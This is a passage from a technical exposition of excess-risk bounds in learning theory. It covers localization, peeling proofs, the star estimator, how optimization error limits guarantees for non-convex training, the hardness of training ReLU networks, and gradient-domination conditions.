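Let ψ(r) be a bound on the difference between the population mean and training average of f_h, valid for all models with E f_h² ≤ r. For a typical class with d parameters, ψ(r) is about √(dr/n). If the ERM has excess risk e, the Bernstein condition puts it among the models with E f_h² ≤ Be, so e ≤ ψ(Be). Ignoring constants, including B, this means

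e ≤ √(de/n), and therefore e ≤ d/n.

We can also reach this result by repeatedly shrinking the set of models. With d = 100 and n = 10,000, start with the whole class, where r = 1. The bound on the excess risk is √(0.01 × 1) = 0.1, the same as the uniform rate √(d/n). Only models with r ≤ 0.1 now matter, and for them the bound is √(0.01 × 0.1) = 0.032. Further rounds give 0.018 and 0.013, and the sequence converges to 0.01, the fixed point r* where ψ(r) = r. The uniform rate would require a million examples to reach 0.01, instead of 10,000.

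The full theorem has large constants. For squared loss and a convex class of linear functions with d parameters, its main term is 705 · d/n. That is about 7 in this example, which is vacuous for a loss between 0 and 1. Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson did not try to optimize the constants. They say that 705 would become 7 if a sharper part of their argument applied to the class of excess losses, which would reduce the bound to about 0.07.

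Excess-risk bounds also cover bounded, nonnegative losses that do not satisfy the Bernstein condition. The excess risk is at most a constant times √(L*r*) + r*, where L* is the population risk of the best model and r* is the fixed point for the losses themselves. With r* = 0.01, this expression is 0.01 if the class contains a perfect model, and about 0.055 if the best model has risk 0.2. So without the condition, the bound gives the fast rate only when L* is close to zero.

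Localization still relies on finding a global minimum. If the model has optimization error o, the same calculation bounds the excess risk by d/n + 2o, again ignoring B and other constants. With d/n = 0.01, a model whose training loss is 0.05 above the minimum gets a bound of 0.11, which loses most of the advantage over the uniform rate.

Localization is still uniform convergence, applied to differences in loss over a smaller set of models, and it works only if the models near h* cannot fit noise. The memorizing model described earlier agrees with h* on almost all new inputs, so it belongs to even the smallest neighbourhood of h*. But its average excess loss on the training sample is −0.2. If the class contains such a model for every sample, ψ(r) is at least 0.2 for every r, and localization cannot show that the excess risk is zero. Similarly, the d/n bound becomes vacuous at d = n, where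 linear regression starts to interpolate. The benign overfitting theorem covers a regime that ordinary localization does not, although Koehler and colleagues recovered its conclusion with uniform convergence over interpolators.

### A simpler proof by peeling

The argument above has a gap. The excess risk e is random and unknown, so ψ(r) has to hold at whatever radius r the trained model requires. Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson close this gap by cutting the class into slices by variance, rescaling the functions in each slice, and recombining them. This requires the Bernstein condition and a ψ that grows no faster than √r.

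Xu and Zeevi (2020), in *Towards Optimal Problem Dependent Generalization Error Bounds in Statistical Learning Theory*, found a shorter proof that needs neither assumption. (Their "generalization error" is the excess risk.) Choose a tiny radius r_0 and keep doubling it until it covers the whole class. Apply the bound ψ at each of these radii, and use the union bound to make them all hold at once. Any model with E f_h² = T above r_0 lies between two successive radii, and the larger is at most 2T. So with high probability, every such model satisfies

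E f_h − (training average of f_h) ≤ ψ(2T).

A bound that holds at all radii at once is called "uniform localized convergence". The failure probability has to be split among the radii, but there are few of them, because going from 10^(−8) to 1 takes about 27 doublings. Splitting a failure probability of 5% among them raises the term log(1/δ) from 3.0 to about 6.3, and this term typically enters the bound divided by n or under a square root.

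The bound also keeps the function ψ itself, where the older theorem uses only the fixed point r*. For classes with d parameters this makes no real difference, because ψ is proportional to √r. For richer classes, ψ(r) can have the form √(r^(1−ρ)/n), where ρ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger for richer classes. Let V be the variance of the best model's loss. Xu and Zeevi obtain an excess risk of order

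V^((1−ρ)/2) · n^(−1/2),

compared with √V · n^(−1/(2+2ρ)) for the best earlier method, as long as V is larger than r*. With ρ = 1/2, V = 0.1 and n = 10,000, these are about 0.006 and 0.015, and with a million examples the ratio between them grows from 2.6 to 5.6.

To achieve this rate, the training rule has to add a penalty that increases with the variance of a model's losses. Plain ERM cannot match it in general. Xu and Zeevi cite a problem where V is zero and the best rate is at most log n/n, but ERM's rate is slower than 1/√n. They prove a similar improvement for plain ERM that depends on the best model's loss instead of its variance, and they extend the peeling argument to gradients.

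### The cost of a non-convex class

For squared loss, the Bernstein condition came from the convexity of the class. A class of two models shows what can happen when the class is not convex. Suppose the labels are +1 or −1 with mean 0.01, and the only models are the constants +1 and −1. Their population risks are 1.98 and 2.02, so choosing −1 gives an excess risk of 0.04. The ERM is −1 whenever the average training label is negative. With n = 10,000, that average has a standard deviation of about 0.01, so the ERM is the wrong model about 16% of the time.

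Optimization is easy here because finding the ERM takes one comparison. The excess loss of −1 relative to +1 is 4y, which has mean 0.04 and mean square 16, so the Bernstein condition would need B = 16/0.04 = 400. The two models are almost equally good but make completely different errors, which cannot happen in a convex class under squared loss.

For any fixed distribution, wrong choices become rare with enough data. With the same mean and a million examples, the ERM almost never chooses wrongly. But if the mean label shrinks with the sample size n as 1/√n, the ERM chooses wrongly about 16% of the time at every n, and each wrong choice has an excess risk of 4/√n. So no bound that holds for all distributions can shrink faster than 1/√n.

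Audibert (2007) proves in *Progressive mixture rules are deviation suboptimal* that for suitable sets of M models, every rule that returns one of them, including penalized ERM and cross-validation, has an expected excess risk of at least order √(log M/n) on some distribution. The result applies to squared loss and other strongly curved losses, but not to the zero-one loss. Lecué (2007) finds in *Suboptimality of Penalized Empirical Risk Minimization in Classification* that the best possible rate is either √(log M/n) or log M/n, depending on how convex the loss is.

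One remedy is to make the class convex by adding all weighted averages of its members. In the example, the class then contains every constant between −1 and +1. The ERM becomes the average training label, which has a population risk of about 1, far below that of either original model. Its excess risk over the best constant averages about 1/n, or 0.0001.

With more models, allowing weighted averages can make the bound worse. The weighted averages of M = 1,000 models can fill a space of d = 999 dimensions, and with n = 10,000 examples the localized rate d/n is about 0.1. The slow rate √(log M/n) for choosing a single model is 0.026, and the fast rate log M/n would be 0.0007.

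### Averaging only two models

Audibert's star estimator reaches the fast rate without using all these averages. It first finds the ERM, then returns whichever weighted average of the ERM and one other model in the class has the lowest training loss. The candidate averages form line segments that meet at the ERM, hence the name. In the example with two constants, the only segment runs from −1 to +1, and the estimator again returns the average training label.

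It works because of an identity for squared loss. The loss of the midpoint between two predictions a and b is

½(a − y)² + ½(b − y)² − ¼(a − b)².

If a model has almost the same training loss as the ERM but makes very different predictions, averaging their predictions lowers the loss substantially. If the predictions are similar, the excess loss has low variance and localization works as usual.

Audibert proves that with high probability the excess risk is at most of order (log M)/n. An older method, the progressive mixture rule, averages all the models with weights that fall exponentially with their past losses. Its excess risk is of order (log M)/n on average, but Audibert shows that it can exceed a constant times 1/√n with a probability that is small but still large enough to matter for high-confidence bounds. Leaving the class is necessary for the fast rate in these problems, but it does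 not guarantee that rate with high confidence.

The constants again matter at moderate sample sizes. For labels and predictions between −1 and 1, *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits* (2010) bounds the star estimator's expected excess risk by 400 log(3M)/n, which is 0.32 for 1,000 models and 10,000 examples. Audibert's bound for plain ERM is 0.15 for the same numbers of models and examples. The star estimator's bound becomes smaller at about 46,000 examples.

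Liang, Rakhlin and Sridharan (2015), in *Learning with Square Loss*, extended the star estimator from finite lists to arbitrary classes. They prove that its output ĥ satisfies

R_n(h) − R_n(ĥ) ≥ c · (average of (ĥ − h)² over the training inputs)

for every h in the class, with c = 1/18. If the class is convex, the star estimator is just the ERM and c = 1. Setting h = h* shows that the middle bracket of the decomposition is at most −c times the squared distance between ĥ and h*. The classical proof discards this bracket, but here it offsets the random fluctuations.

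This leads to a new complexity measure, the offset Rademacher complexity. For a class G of functions g, it is

E sup_g (1/n) Σ [ σ_i g(x_i) − c g(x_i)² ],

where the σ_i are random signs. In the proof, g stands for a difference between two models. When g is large, the negative square outweighs the random term, so distant models drop out without any need to solve for a fixed point. For linear functions with d parameters the value is d/(4cn), or 0.0025 in the running example with c = 1. For N functions it is at most log N/(2cn). Lowering c from 1 to 1/18 makes both expressions 18 times larger, so the non-convex case has the same rate with a worse constant.

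Later, *Localization, Convexity, and Star Aggregation* (2021) extended the method from squared loss to other curved losses, and *Exponential Tail Local Rademacher Complexity Risk Bounds Without the Bernstein Condition* (2022) gave high-probability bounds in terms of the offset complexity.

The star estimator is easy to compute for a short list of models, because it needs only one comparison of training losses and a one-dimensional search along each segment. For a class of neural networks, it requires finding a network that globally minimizes the training loss, then globally minimizing the loss again over all averages of that network with another in the class. The estimator removes the statistical disadvantage of a non-convex class but makes optimization harder.

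## Why does non-convex training weaken excess-risk guarantees?

The classical theorem, localization and the star estimator all assume a global minimizer of the training loss. Non-convex training isn't guaranteed to find one, and the gap between the loss it reaches and the global minimum enters the excess-risk bound as an optimization error that is usually impossible to measure.

Foster and colleagues point out that minimizing a non-convex training loss can be intractable in the worst case. Gradient methods are guaranteed to find only an approximate stationary point, where the gradient of the training loss is close to zero.

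### From a small gradient to an unknown loss

Suppose the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance in weight space. One step of gradient descent with step size 1/β then lowers the training loss by at least ‖∇R_n(w)‖²/(2β). If β = 10 and training starts at a loss of 2, the gradient can be longer than 0.01 at the start of at most 400,000 steps, because the loss cannot fall below zero. Sutherland gives a similar result for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which needs on the order of 1/g⁴ steps to reach a gradient of expected length g.

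Neither result bounds the loss at the point where training stops. In a convex problem, the small gradient would bound it, because the optimization error is at most the gradient norm times the distance to a minimizer. With a gradient norm of 0.01 and a minimizer at most 2 away, the error is at most 0.02. This bound does not hold for non-convex losses in general, although some satisfy a substitute such as gradient domination.

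Sutherland's simplest counterexample is a network with one weight, h(x) = max(0, wx), and one training example, x = 1 with label 1. The squared loss is (w − 1)² when w is positive and 1 when w is negative. At w = −2 the loss is flat, so the gradient is zero, but the optimization error is 1. If the starting weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, gradient descent gets stuck half the time.

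Bad local minima can also appear in larger networks, with almost any activation function. Deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices with no nonlinearity in between, are an exception because all their local minima are global. Even in these networks, gradient descent can take exponentially long to get past saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some direction. Researchers have not settled whether SGD runs into bad local minima in realistic networks on realistic data.

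The difficulty remains even when the population risk is well behaved. Foster and colleagues note that random variation in the sample can spoil the shape of the training loss. Suppose the population risk is the convex function R(w) = w² + 0.01, and the training loss on one sample is R_n(w) = w² + 0.01 + 0.01 sin(100w). The two never differ by more than 0.01, but the sine term has a slope of up to 1, which creates local minima throughout the range from about −0.5 to 0.5. Gradient descent with small steps from w = 0.45 stops near w = 0.41, where the excess risk is 0.17.

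### What a training loss of 0.30 certifies

For the earlier class of 1,000 models and 10,000 examples, ε = 0.023. If training ends at a loss of 0.30 and the loss is never negative, the optimization error could be anything from 0 to 0.30, so the excess-risk bound we can certify is 2 × 0.023 + 0.30 = 0.346.

The excess-risk theorem gives a weaker bound here than uniform convergence alone. Uniform convergence bounds the trained model's population risk by 0.323, and its excess risk cannot be larger than that because the best model's risk is at least zero. Unless we know something about the lowest training loss, the theorem does not help us compare the trained model with the best one.

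Now suppose the lowest training loss in the class is 0.28. The ERM theorem's bound of 0.046 does not apply, because the trained model is not an ERM. The bound of 0.346 applies but is loose. Using the actual optimization error of 0.02 gives a much tighter valid bound of 0.066, but it can't be checked because nobody knows that the lowest training loss is 0.28. More data would reduce ε but would not reveal the optimization error.

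It is easier to show that training missed the minimum loss than that it reached it. If the first run ends at a training loss of 0.30 and a second run on the same data reaches 0.12, the first run had an optimization error of at least 0.18 and therefore an excess risk of at least 0.134. But even many runs ending at 0.30 would not prove that 0.30 is the minimum, because that requires a lower bound on the training loss of every model in the class.

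Contradictory examples can provide a lower bound on the lowest training error. With the zero-one loss, suppose the 10,000 examples include 1,000 separate pairs, each with the same input but different labels. Every model then makes at least 1,000 errors, so the lowest training error is at least 0.10 and the certified excess-risk bound falls from 0.346 to 0.246. This seldom helps with data such as photographs, which rarely repeat exactly.

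### Optimization error as an explicit term

Many theorems that prove fast rates for regression with deep networks concern the least-squares network, a global minimizer of the squared training loss. In *Over-parametrized deep neural networks do not generalize well*, Kohler and Krzyżak (2019) point out that nobody can compute this network exactly, because the objective is non-convex, and that in practice people approximate it with gradient descent.

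Johannes Schmidt-Hieber's 2020 theorem on deep ReLU networks does not assume that training finds a global minimizer. It covers any method that returns a network from a class that limits the number of nonzero weights. Let Δ be the expected optimization error, and let φ be the rate that a global minimizer would achieve. The expected squared distance between the trained network and the true regression function is at most of order φ + Δ, up to logarithmic factors. When Δ is clearly larger than φ, this expected distance is also at least a constant times Δ, so a better proof could not remove Δ from the bound.

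The rate φ depends on the structure of the true function. Suppose the function has ten inputs and is a sum of ten twice-differentiable functions, one for each input. Then φ is about n^(−4/5), which is 0.0006 for n = 10,000 examples if we ignore constants and logarithms. Without the additive structure, φ would be about n^(−2/7), or 0.07. To get the full benefit of the structure, the training loss has to end within about 0.0006 of its minimum.

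Label noise makes the optimization error hard to measure. If the noise has a variance of 0.25, even the true function has a training loss of about 0.25. A final training loss of 0.30 then means an optimization error of roughly 0.05, but only someone who knows the noise variance can calculate this.

### How hard is it to reach the minimum?

A training algorithm that always found a global minimum would remove the unknown term, but complexity theory indicates that no fast algorithm can do this for every data set. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it could be used to solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, in polynomial time. If P ≠ NP, as most researchers believe, NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm.

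Blum and Rivest's classic 1992 proof that training is NP-hard concerns threshold units, which output only 0 or 1. Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks*, say it is unclear how to derive hardness for ReLU networks from that result, although other papers cite it for this purpose. They prove directly that minimizing the squared training loss is NP-hard even for a single ReLU.

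The proof encodes the set cover problem, which asks how few of the given sets are enough to include every element. The ReLU has one weight for each set. Each element has a training example with label 0, for which the ReLU's input is the sum of the weights of the sets containing that element, plus a weight that another example holds near 1. The output can be close to 0 only if at least one of those sets has a clearly negative weight, which marks it as part of the cover. One further example per set adds a small error γ² if that set's weight is clearly negative. The lowest total squared error is therefore γ² times the size of the smallest cover, so computing that error solves set cover.

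Linear programming can at least decide quickly whether a single ReLU can reach zero loss. But for any fixed number of two or more ReLUs, finding a perfect fit is NP-hard even when one exists. This also rules out fast algorithms that guarantee a loss within some factor of the minimum, because they would have to find a perfect fit whenever the minimum is zero.

Training can be computationally hard even when the inputs are low-dimensional. In *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, Froese and Hertrich (2023) prove that deciding whether a two-layer ReLU network can reach zero loss is NP-hard with only two inputs. In their proof, groups of four ReLUs form straight ridges across the plane, and the training points limit each ridge to a fixed list of directions. Choosing directions that fit all the points solves an NP-hard logic puzzle, and the number of ReLUs grows with the size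 of the puzzle. The best exact algorithm they cite takes on the order of 2^k · n^(dk) steps for k ReLUs, n examples and d inputs, which is about 10^43 steps for ten ReLUs, 100 examples and two inputs.

Because training is computationally hard, it is also difficult to verify that a model is a global minimum. Finding weights with a lower loss gives a short proof that it is not. But if there were also a short, checkable proof whenever no weights reach a given loss, then NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

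An excess-risk bound needs a small absolute optimization error, not an exact minimum. Goel and colleagues give an algorithm that trains a network of k ReLUs to within ε of the lowest loss, provided the weight vectors and inputs have length at most 1. Its running time is 2^(O(k⁵/ε²)) times a polynomial in the size of the data. This is polynomial for fixed k and ε, so NP-hardness does not rule out an optimization error of 0.1 for a very small network. But even with one ReLU and ε = 0.1, the exponential factor is about 2^100, ignoring the constant in the exponent.

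### What changed in October 2026

Some stronger results, which limit the running time more precisely, relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. ETH is the hypothesis that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c > 0. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that refutes it. Lance Fortnow gives the algorithm's running time as a polynomial times 2^(O(n log log n/√(log n))) in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. Anthropic published a separate refutation in *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

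| Result on training ReLU networks | Assumption | Support after the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| No polynomial-time exact training, even for one ReLU | P ≠ NP | Unchanged |
| No polynomial-time test for zero loss with two inputs | P ≠ NP | Unchanged |
| For four ReLUs and zero loss, the power of n in the running time must grow with the number of inputs d | FPT ≠ W[1] | Assumption still open |
| That power must grow at least in proportion to d | ETH | Lost |
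| When zero loss is possible, getting within ε of it takes time exponential in 1/ε | Gap-ETH | Lost |
| Getting within ε of the minimum for one ReLU takes time exponential in 1/ε² | A hypothesis about dense subgraphs | Lost |

FPT ≠ W[1] is the conjecture that no algorithm can solve certain problems, such as finding k mutually connected vertices in a graph, in time f(k) times a fixed power of the graph's size. ETH implies this conjecture, so the refutation removes one reason to believe it but does not disprove it.

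Gap-ETH is the hypothesis that even distinguishing satisfiable formulas from those that are far from satisfiable takes exponential time. An algorithm that decides satisfiability exactly can make this distinction, so Gap-ETH is false too. Goel and colleagues' subgraph hypothesis is that even approximating the largest number of edges among κ vertices takes exponential time in graphs where each vertex has a bounded number of neighbours. This hypothesis also fails, because one can write the exact question as a 3-SAT formula whose size is proportional to the number of vertices, and the new algorithm solves that formula in subexponential time.

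Losing this support does not make the lower bounds false. Fortnow makes the same point about the consequences of ETH in general, and adds that the new algorithm does not help with many other NP problems, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The algorithm also has no practical effect on training. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

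These hardness results all concern the worst case. They imply that every fast training algorithm fails on some data sets, which may look nothing like photographs or text. Sutherland makes this point about a similar theorem that other researchers had used to argue that human-like AI is out of reach. The theorem shows that every fast learning algorithm fails on some distributions, but not that it fails on a particular distribution of interest.

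### Zero training loss as a certificate

The unknown optimization error is zero when the training loss is zero, because a model with zero training loss is an empirical risk minimizer (ERM) even if the objective is non-convex. Anyone can check this by computing the training loss. A small training loss is nearly as good, since a loss of 0.002 means the optimization error is at most 0.002.

Zhang and colleagues found that large networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, even with random labels. This is consistent with the hardness results, because Froese and Hertrich assume fewer hidden units than examples, which excludes the wide two-layer networks that can fit any labels. *Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network* (2018) gives a randomized polynomial-time training algorithm for networks with exactly as many ReLUs as examples.

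On data with label noise, however, a zero-loss certificate rules out a tight uniform bound. In the earlier example where one label in five is wrong, ε must be at least 0.2 if a model in the class has zero training error. If uniform convergence holds there with ε = 0.023, no model in the class can have a training error below 0.177. Without label noise, zero training loss and a small ε can occur together, and the classical theorem then works as well for non-convex training as for convex training.

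Many models finish training with a loss well above zero. A language model's loss stays positive because most passages have several plausible next words, and training does not show how much of the remaining loss better weights could remove. If the training objective includes a weight penalty, a model can fit the labels perfectly without minimizing the objective.

### Global minima of different quality

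When a class can fit any labels, reaching zero training loss removes the optimization error, but the uniform convergence bound ε remains vacuous. Such a class contains many global minima of the training loss, and some generalize terribly, like Sutherland's degree-14 polynomial.

The random-label experiments suggest how to build a similar example with neural networks. One could give wrong labels to half of a set of 50,000 photographs and train a network until it fits every label. The network would have zero training error on the 25,000 correctly labelled photographs but would misclassify the other 25,000, which come from the same source. A network trained on 50,000 correct labels would also have zero training error on the first 25,000, so that error does not distinguish the two networks.

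Kohler and Krzyżak prove that in some problems every global minimum of the training loss generalizes poorly. Suppose an input takes one of n equally likely values, the sample has n examples, and each label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The best prediction is 0 everywhere. About 37% of the values appear exactly once in a typical large sample, and a model with the lowest possible squared loss on the sample must predict +1 or −1 at each of these. Its excess risk is therefore at least about 0.37, however large n is.

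The theorem covers any method whose training loss is close enough to the lowest any function could reach. For every sample size n of at least 10, some distribution of this kind gives the method an expected excess risk of at least about 1/5. For a very wide network trained by gradient descent, the corresponding lower bound is 1/6 for large n. By contrast, with two inputs and a twice-differentiable true function, the best possible rate is n^(−2/3), or about 0.002 for 10,000 examples, ignoring constants.

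This result depends on the inputs taking only finitely many values. Kohler and Krzyżak acknowledge that other researchers have found interpolating methods that achieve the best possible rate when the inputs have a density bounded away from zero and infinity. The theorem applies to every global minimum, so it also does not compare them.

*Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) gives a more favourable result. Under its assumptions, every ERM in a class of networks is nearly as accurate on new data as the best network in the class. The bound on the difference has one term that falls as 1/W, where W is the network size, and others that fall as 1/√N, where N is the number of examples. The paper also concludes that when the network is too small, for some distributions accurate networks exist but minimizing the training loss does not find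 them.

Results like this are easier to obtain when fitting the labels is not enough to make a network a global minimum. For example, with logistic loss and bounded weights, a network that classifies every example correctly can still lower its loss by becoming more confident, so far fewer networks are global minima. But the lowest possible loss is then above zero, so we can no longer confirm that training has found a global minimum by checking that the training loss is zero.

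### Interpolating networks chosen at random

Even if bad global minima exist, they might be rare. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) study a learner that picks its weights uniformly at random from all settings that fit the training data, with no preference for simple functions. They build on Buzaglo and colleagues (2024), who analysed networks whose weights can take only finitely many values.

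The argument compares volumes in weight space. Suppose the labels contain no noise, and weights that almost exactly reproduce the true function fill at least a fraction v of the space. All of these weights fit the training data, so the interpolating weights also fill at least v. Now consider networks that err on more than a fraction t of new inputs. Each has at most a (1 − t)^n chance of fitting n random examples, so the bad networks that fit the data fill at most e^(−tn) of the space on average. The probability that a random interpolating network is bad is therefore at most e^(−tn)/v. Setting this equal to δ gives

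t = ( ln(1/v) + ln(1/δ) ) / n.

If v = 2^(−1,000), n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the error rate is at most 0.007 with 95% probability. The bound depends on how much space the good networks fill, not on how many bad networks the class contains.

The good networks fill a surprisingly large share if a small network can represent the true function. Suppose the small network has d layers of w units and the large one has D layers of W units. To reproduce the small network, w units in each layer of the large one must receive essentially no input from the other units. This constrains about wWD weights, while most of the roughly W²D weights can take almost any value. Madhow and Wang show that with high probability the error rate, meaning how often the network misses the true value by more than a chosen tolerance, is at most of order wdWD/n, up to logarithms and a factor for the numbers of inputs and outputs.

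The bound is still large. With w = 5, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the large network has about 9 million weights. For ten inputs between −1 and 1, weights between −1 and 1, and a tolerance of 0.01, the bound is roughly 3.4 million divided by n, before including another constant that grows with the numbers of inputs and outputs. The bound is therefore uninformative for networks of this size trained on a few hundred thousand examples.

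Label noise weakens the result further. If m of the n labels are wrong, the bound becomes of order W(wD + m)d/n. With 1% of labels wrong and W = 1,000, this exceeds 10, so the bound is vacuous. The random network might still do well, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

Nobody can run this learner on a large network, and SGD does not choose uniformly among interpolating weights. The theorem makes it more plausible that an ordinary global minimum generalizes when the labels are clean and a small network explains them, but it does not guarantee that training finds such a minimum. In Livni's convex problems, where good minimizers also exist, gradient descent can do as badly as the worst ERM.

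## When does a near-zero gradient guarantee low excess risk?

Gradient methods can bring the gradient of a non-convex training loss close to zero, even when no fast algorithm can find the global minimum. For some models this is enough to bound the excess risk. Their population risk satisfies gradient domination, which means that for some constants A > 0 and α between 1 and 2, every weight vector w in the class satisfies

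R(w) − R(w*) ≤ A · ‖∇R(w)‖^α.

Any point where the population gradient is zero must then be a best model, so the population risk has no saddle points and no local minima that aren't global. The case α = 2 is the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality, which dates from 1963. Most authors write it with a constant μ, where A = 1/(2μ). Near the minimum, a larger α gives a stronger guarantee. With A = 1 and a gradient of length 0.01, the excess risk is at most 0.01 if α = 1 and 0.0001 if α = 2.

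### A non-convex function with one stationary point

Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, give the example

F(w) = w² + 3 sin²(w).

The second derivative of F, 2 + 6 cos(2w), falls to −4 near w = 1.57, so F is not convex. But its slope, 2w + 3 sin(2w), is zero only at the minimum, w = 0. As w increases from 0, the slope rises, drops to about 1.5 near w = 2.2, and then rises again.

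F satisfies the PL inequality with μ = 1/32, so F(w) − F(0) is at most 16 times the squared slope. A slope of 0.01 therefore guarantees that F is within 0.0016 of its minimum. This bound is cautious, since the slope is 0.01 only at about w = 0.00125, where F is 0.000006.

The inequality also guarantees that gradient descent converges to the minimum value, even when the function is not convex. As before, a step of size 1/L lowers the function by at least ‖∇F‖²/(2L), where L limits how fast the gradient changes. By the PL inequality, this decrease is at least a fraction μ/L of the error, the gap between the current value and the minimum. Here L = 8, so each step removes at least 1/256 of the remaining error, and about 1,800 steps are enough to reduce it a thousandfold.

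A function can satisfy the PL inequality without having a unique minimizer. Karimi and colleagues show that every least-squares problem satisfies it, including those in which many weight vectors fit the data equally well. They also consider a weaker condition called quadratic growth, which only requires the function to rise at least quadratically with distance from its minimizers. They show that this condition doesn't guarantee low excess risk when the gradient is near zero, because it allows local minima that aren't global.

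### From the training gradient to the excess risk

In learning, the inequality has to hold for the population risk, but the algorithm sees only the training loss. Foster and colleagues connect the two through uniform convergence of gradients. For any w,

‖∇R(w)‖ ≤ ‖∇R_n(w)‖ + ‖∇R(w) − ∇R_n(w)‖.

Let G_n be the largest value of the last term over the whole class. Substituting this into the domination inequality gives

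R(w) − R(w*) ≤ A · ( ‖∇R_n(w)‖ + G_n )^α.

Changing one training example moves G_n by at most a constant over n, so with high probability G_n is within about 1/√n of its expected value. The bound holds for any algorithm, just like an ordinary uniform bound. It replaces the optimization error with the norm of the training gradient, which can be computed.

For F, with a training gradient of length 0.01 and G_n = 0.05, the bound is 16 × 0.06² = 0.058. If more data reduces G_n to 0.005, the bound falls to 0.0036.

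The gradients of the training loss must be close to those of the population risk, but the training loss does not have to satisfy gradient domination itself. In the earlier example with a small ripple in the training loss, the two functions had nearly equal values, but their slopes differed by up to 1. The population risk, w² + 0.01, satisfies the PL inequality with A = 1/4, so the excess risk at a stationary point of the training loss is at most 0.25. This bound is not far above the excess risk of 0.17 where gradient descent stopped.

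### Rates for generalized linear models

Foster and colleagues apply this method to models that predict the probability of a label y (0 or 1) as σ(w·x), where σ is an increasing function such as the logistic curve. With squared loss, the objective is not convex in w. They assume that

- inputs have length at most r and weight vectors have length at most B;
- the first two derivatives of σ are at most C, and its slope is at least c > 0 over the range of possible values of w·x;
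- the model is correct, so that the true probability of label 1 is σ(w*·x) for some w* in the class.

Under the last assumption, the excess risk is the average of (σ(w·x) − σ(w*·x))², and

∇R(w)·(w − w*) = 2 E[ (σ(w·x) − σ(w*·x)) · σ′(w·x) · (w·x − w*·x) ].

Because σ is increasing, the two differences have the same sign, so the expression inside the expectation is never negative. The bounds on the slope of σ then make the right-hand side at least 2c/C times the excess risk. Convexity would give an inequality of this kind, but here it follows from the form of the model. Since w and w* are at most 2B apart, the excess risk is at most (BC/c)‖∇R(w)‖, which is gradient domination with α = 1.

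For α = 2, the inputs must also vary in every direction. If their smallest variance in any direction is λ_min, a small gradient implies that w is close to w*, and the constant becomes C/(4c³λ_min).

The last step is to bound G_n. The gradient of the loss on one example is the input x times a number that depends smoothly on w·x. Up to constants, the Rademacher complexity of this number is therefore no larger than that of linear prediction. A randomly signed sum of n inputs has length at most about r√n. Neither bound depends on the number of parameters d, so G_n is of order 1/√n in any dimension.

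For a model whose training gradient is at most of order 1/√n, this gives two rates:

- an excess risk of order 1/√n, whatever the dimension;
- an excess risk of order 1/(λ_min n).

The variances add up to at most r², so λ_min is at most r²/d, and the second rate is at best d/n. With n = 10,000, the first rate is 0.01, ignoring constants, and the second can improve on it only when d is below about 100. In a version for sparse models, the number of nonzero weights in w* plays the role of d.

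The 1/√n rate matches that of one-pass SGD on convex problems, but here the algorithm can reuse the data any number of times. The theorem applies only inside the ball of allowed weights, which gradient methods can leave. Foster and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the squared length of w. With the right penalty, every stationary point of the penalized training loss has an excess risk of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors.

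The constants can be very large. For the logistic curve with B = r = 1, c is about 0.2, and with C = 1 the constant BC/c is about 5. With B = 10, the curve is almost flat at the ends of the range, so c falls to 0.000045 and BC/c rises to about 220,000. The constant for α = 2 is even larger because it contains c³.

### A single ReLU

The argument for G_n fails when the gradient is discontinuous in w. Foster and colleagues consider the loss max(0, −y·(w·x)) with labels ±1, which is a single ReLU applied to a linear function. The gradient on an example is −yx if w misclassifies the example and zero otherwise, so an arbitrarily small change in w can switch the gradient on or off. They prove that the Rademacher complexity of the gradients can be of order √(d/n), or a constant once d reaches n.

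For example, suppose all labels are +1 and each of n inputs has two equal components, one in a direction shared by all the inputs and one in a private direction of its own. The signs of the n weights on the private directions can be chosen to switch on exactly the examples with random sign +1. Their gradients then add up along the shared direction instead of cancelling. If the inputs have length 1, the sum divided by n has length at least about 0.35 for any n. The private weights need not be longer than 1/√n, and weights that small would barely affect a smooth loss.

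A margin condition removes the dependence on dimension. It requires that only a limited share of the training examples lie close to the boundary w·x = 0. Under one such condition, the rate is n^(−1/12), which is 0.46 at n = 10,000. Halving that value takes 4,096 times as much data.

### Population and training landscapes

Mei, Bai and Montanari (2016), in *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses*, prove that the training loss has no bad local minima in several problems. This is stronger than a bound at approximate stationary points, which does not rule out such minima. They show that gradients and Hessians (matrices of second derivatives) converge uniformly at a rate of √(d log n/n), provided n is at least a constant times d log d and individual gradients and Hessians are not too variable.

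The training loss then has a similar shape to the population risk. Suppose the population gradient has norm greater than 0.1 except near a few stationary points. If the training gradient is within 0.05 of the population gradient everywhere, the training loss has no stationary points outside those regions. Suppose also that, near each population stationary point, every eigenvalue of the population Hessian is clearly positive or clearly negative. The training loss has nearly the same curvature there, so it has exactly one stationary point of the same kind (minimum or saddle, for example) nearby, at most about √(d log n/n) away.

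Mei and colleagues apply this to the same models σ(w·x) and to robust regression, whose loss levels off for large errors so that outliers have little influence. In both cases, with high probability the training loss has a single local minimum. Gradient descent converges to it exponentially fast from any starting point in a large ball around w*, at a rate that doesn't depend on n or d. For an equal mixture of two Gaussians, the training loss has two global minima, which differ only in the order of the clusters. With sparse weights and a suitable penalty, the required sample size depends on the number of nonzero weights and only logarithmically on d.

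### Localized gradient bounds

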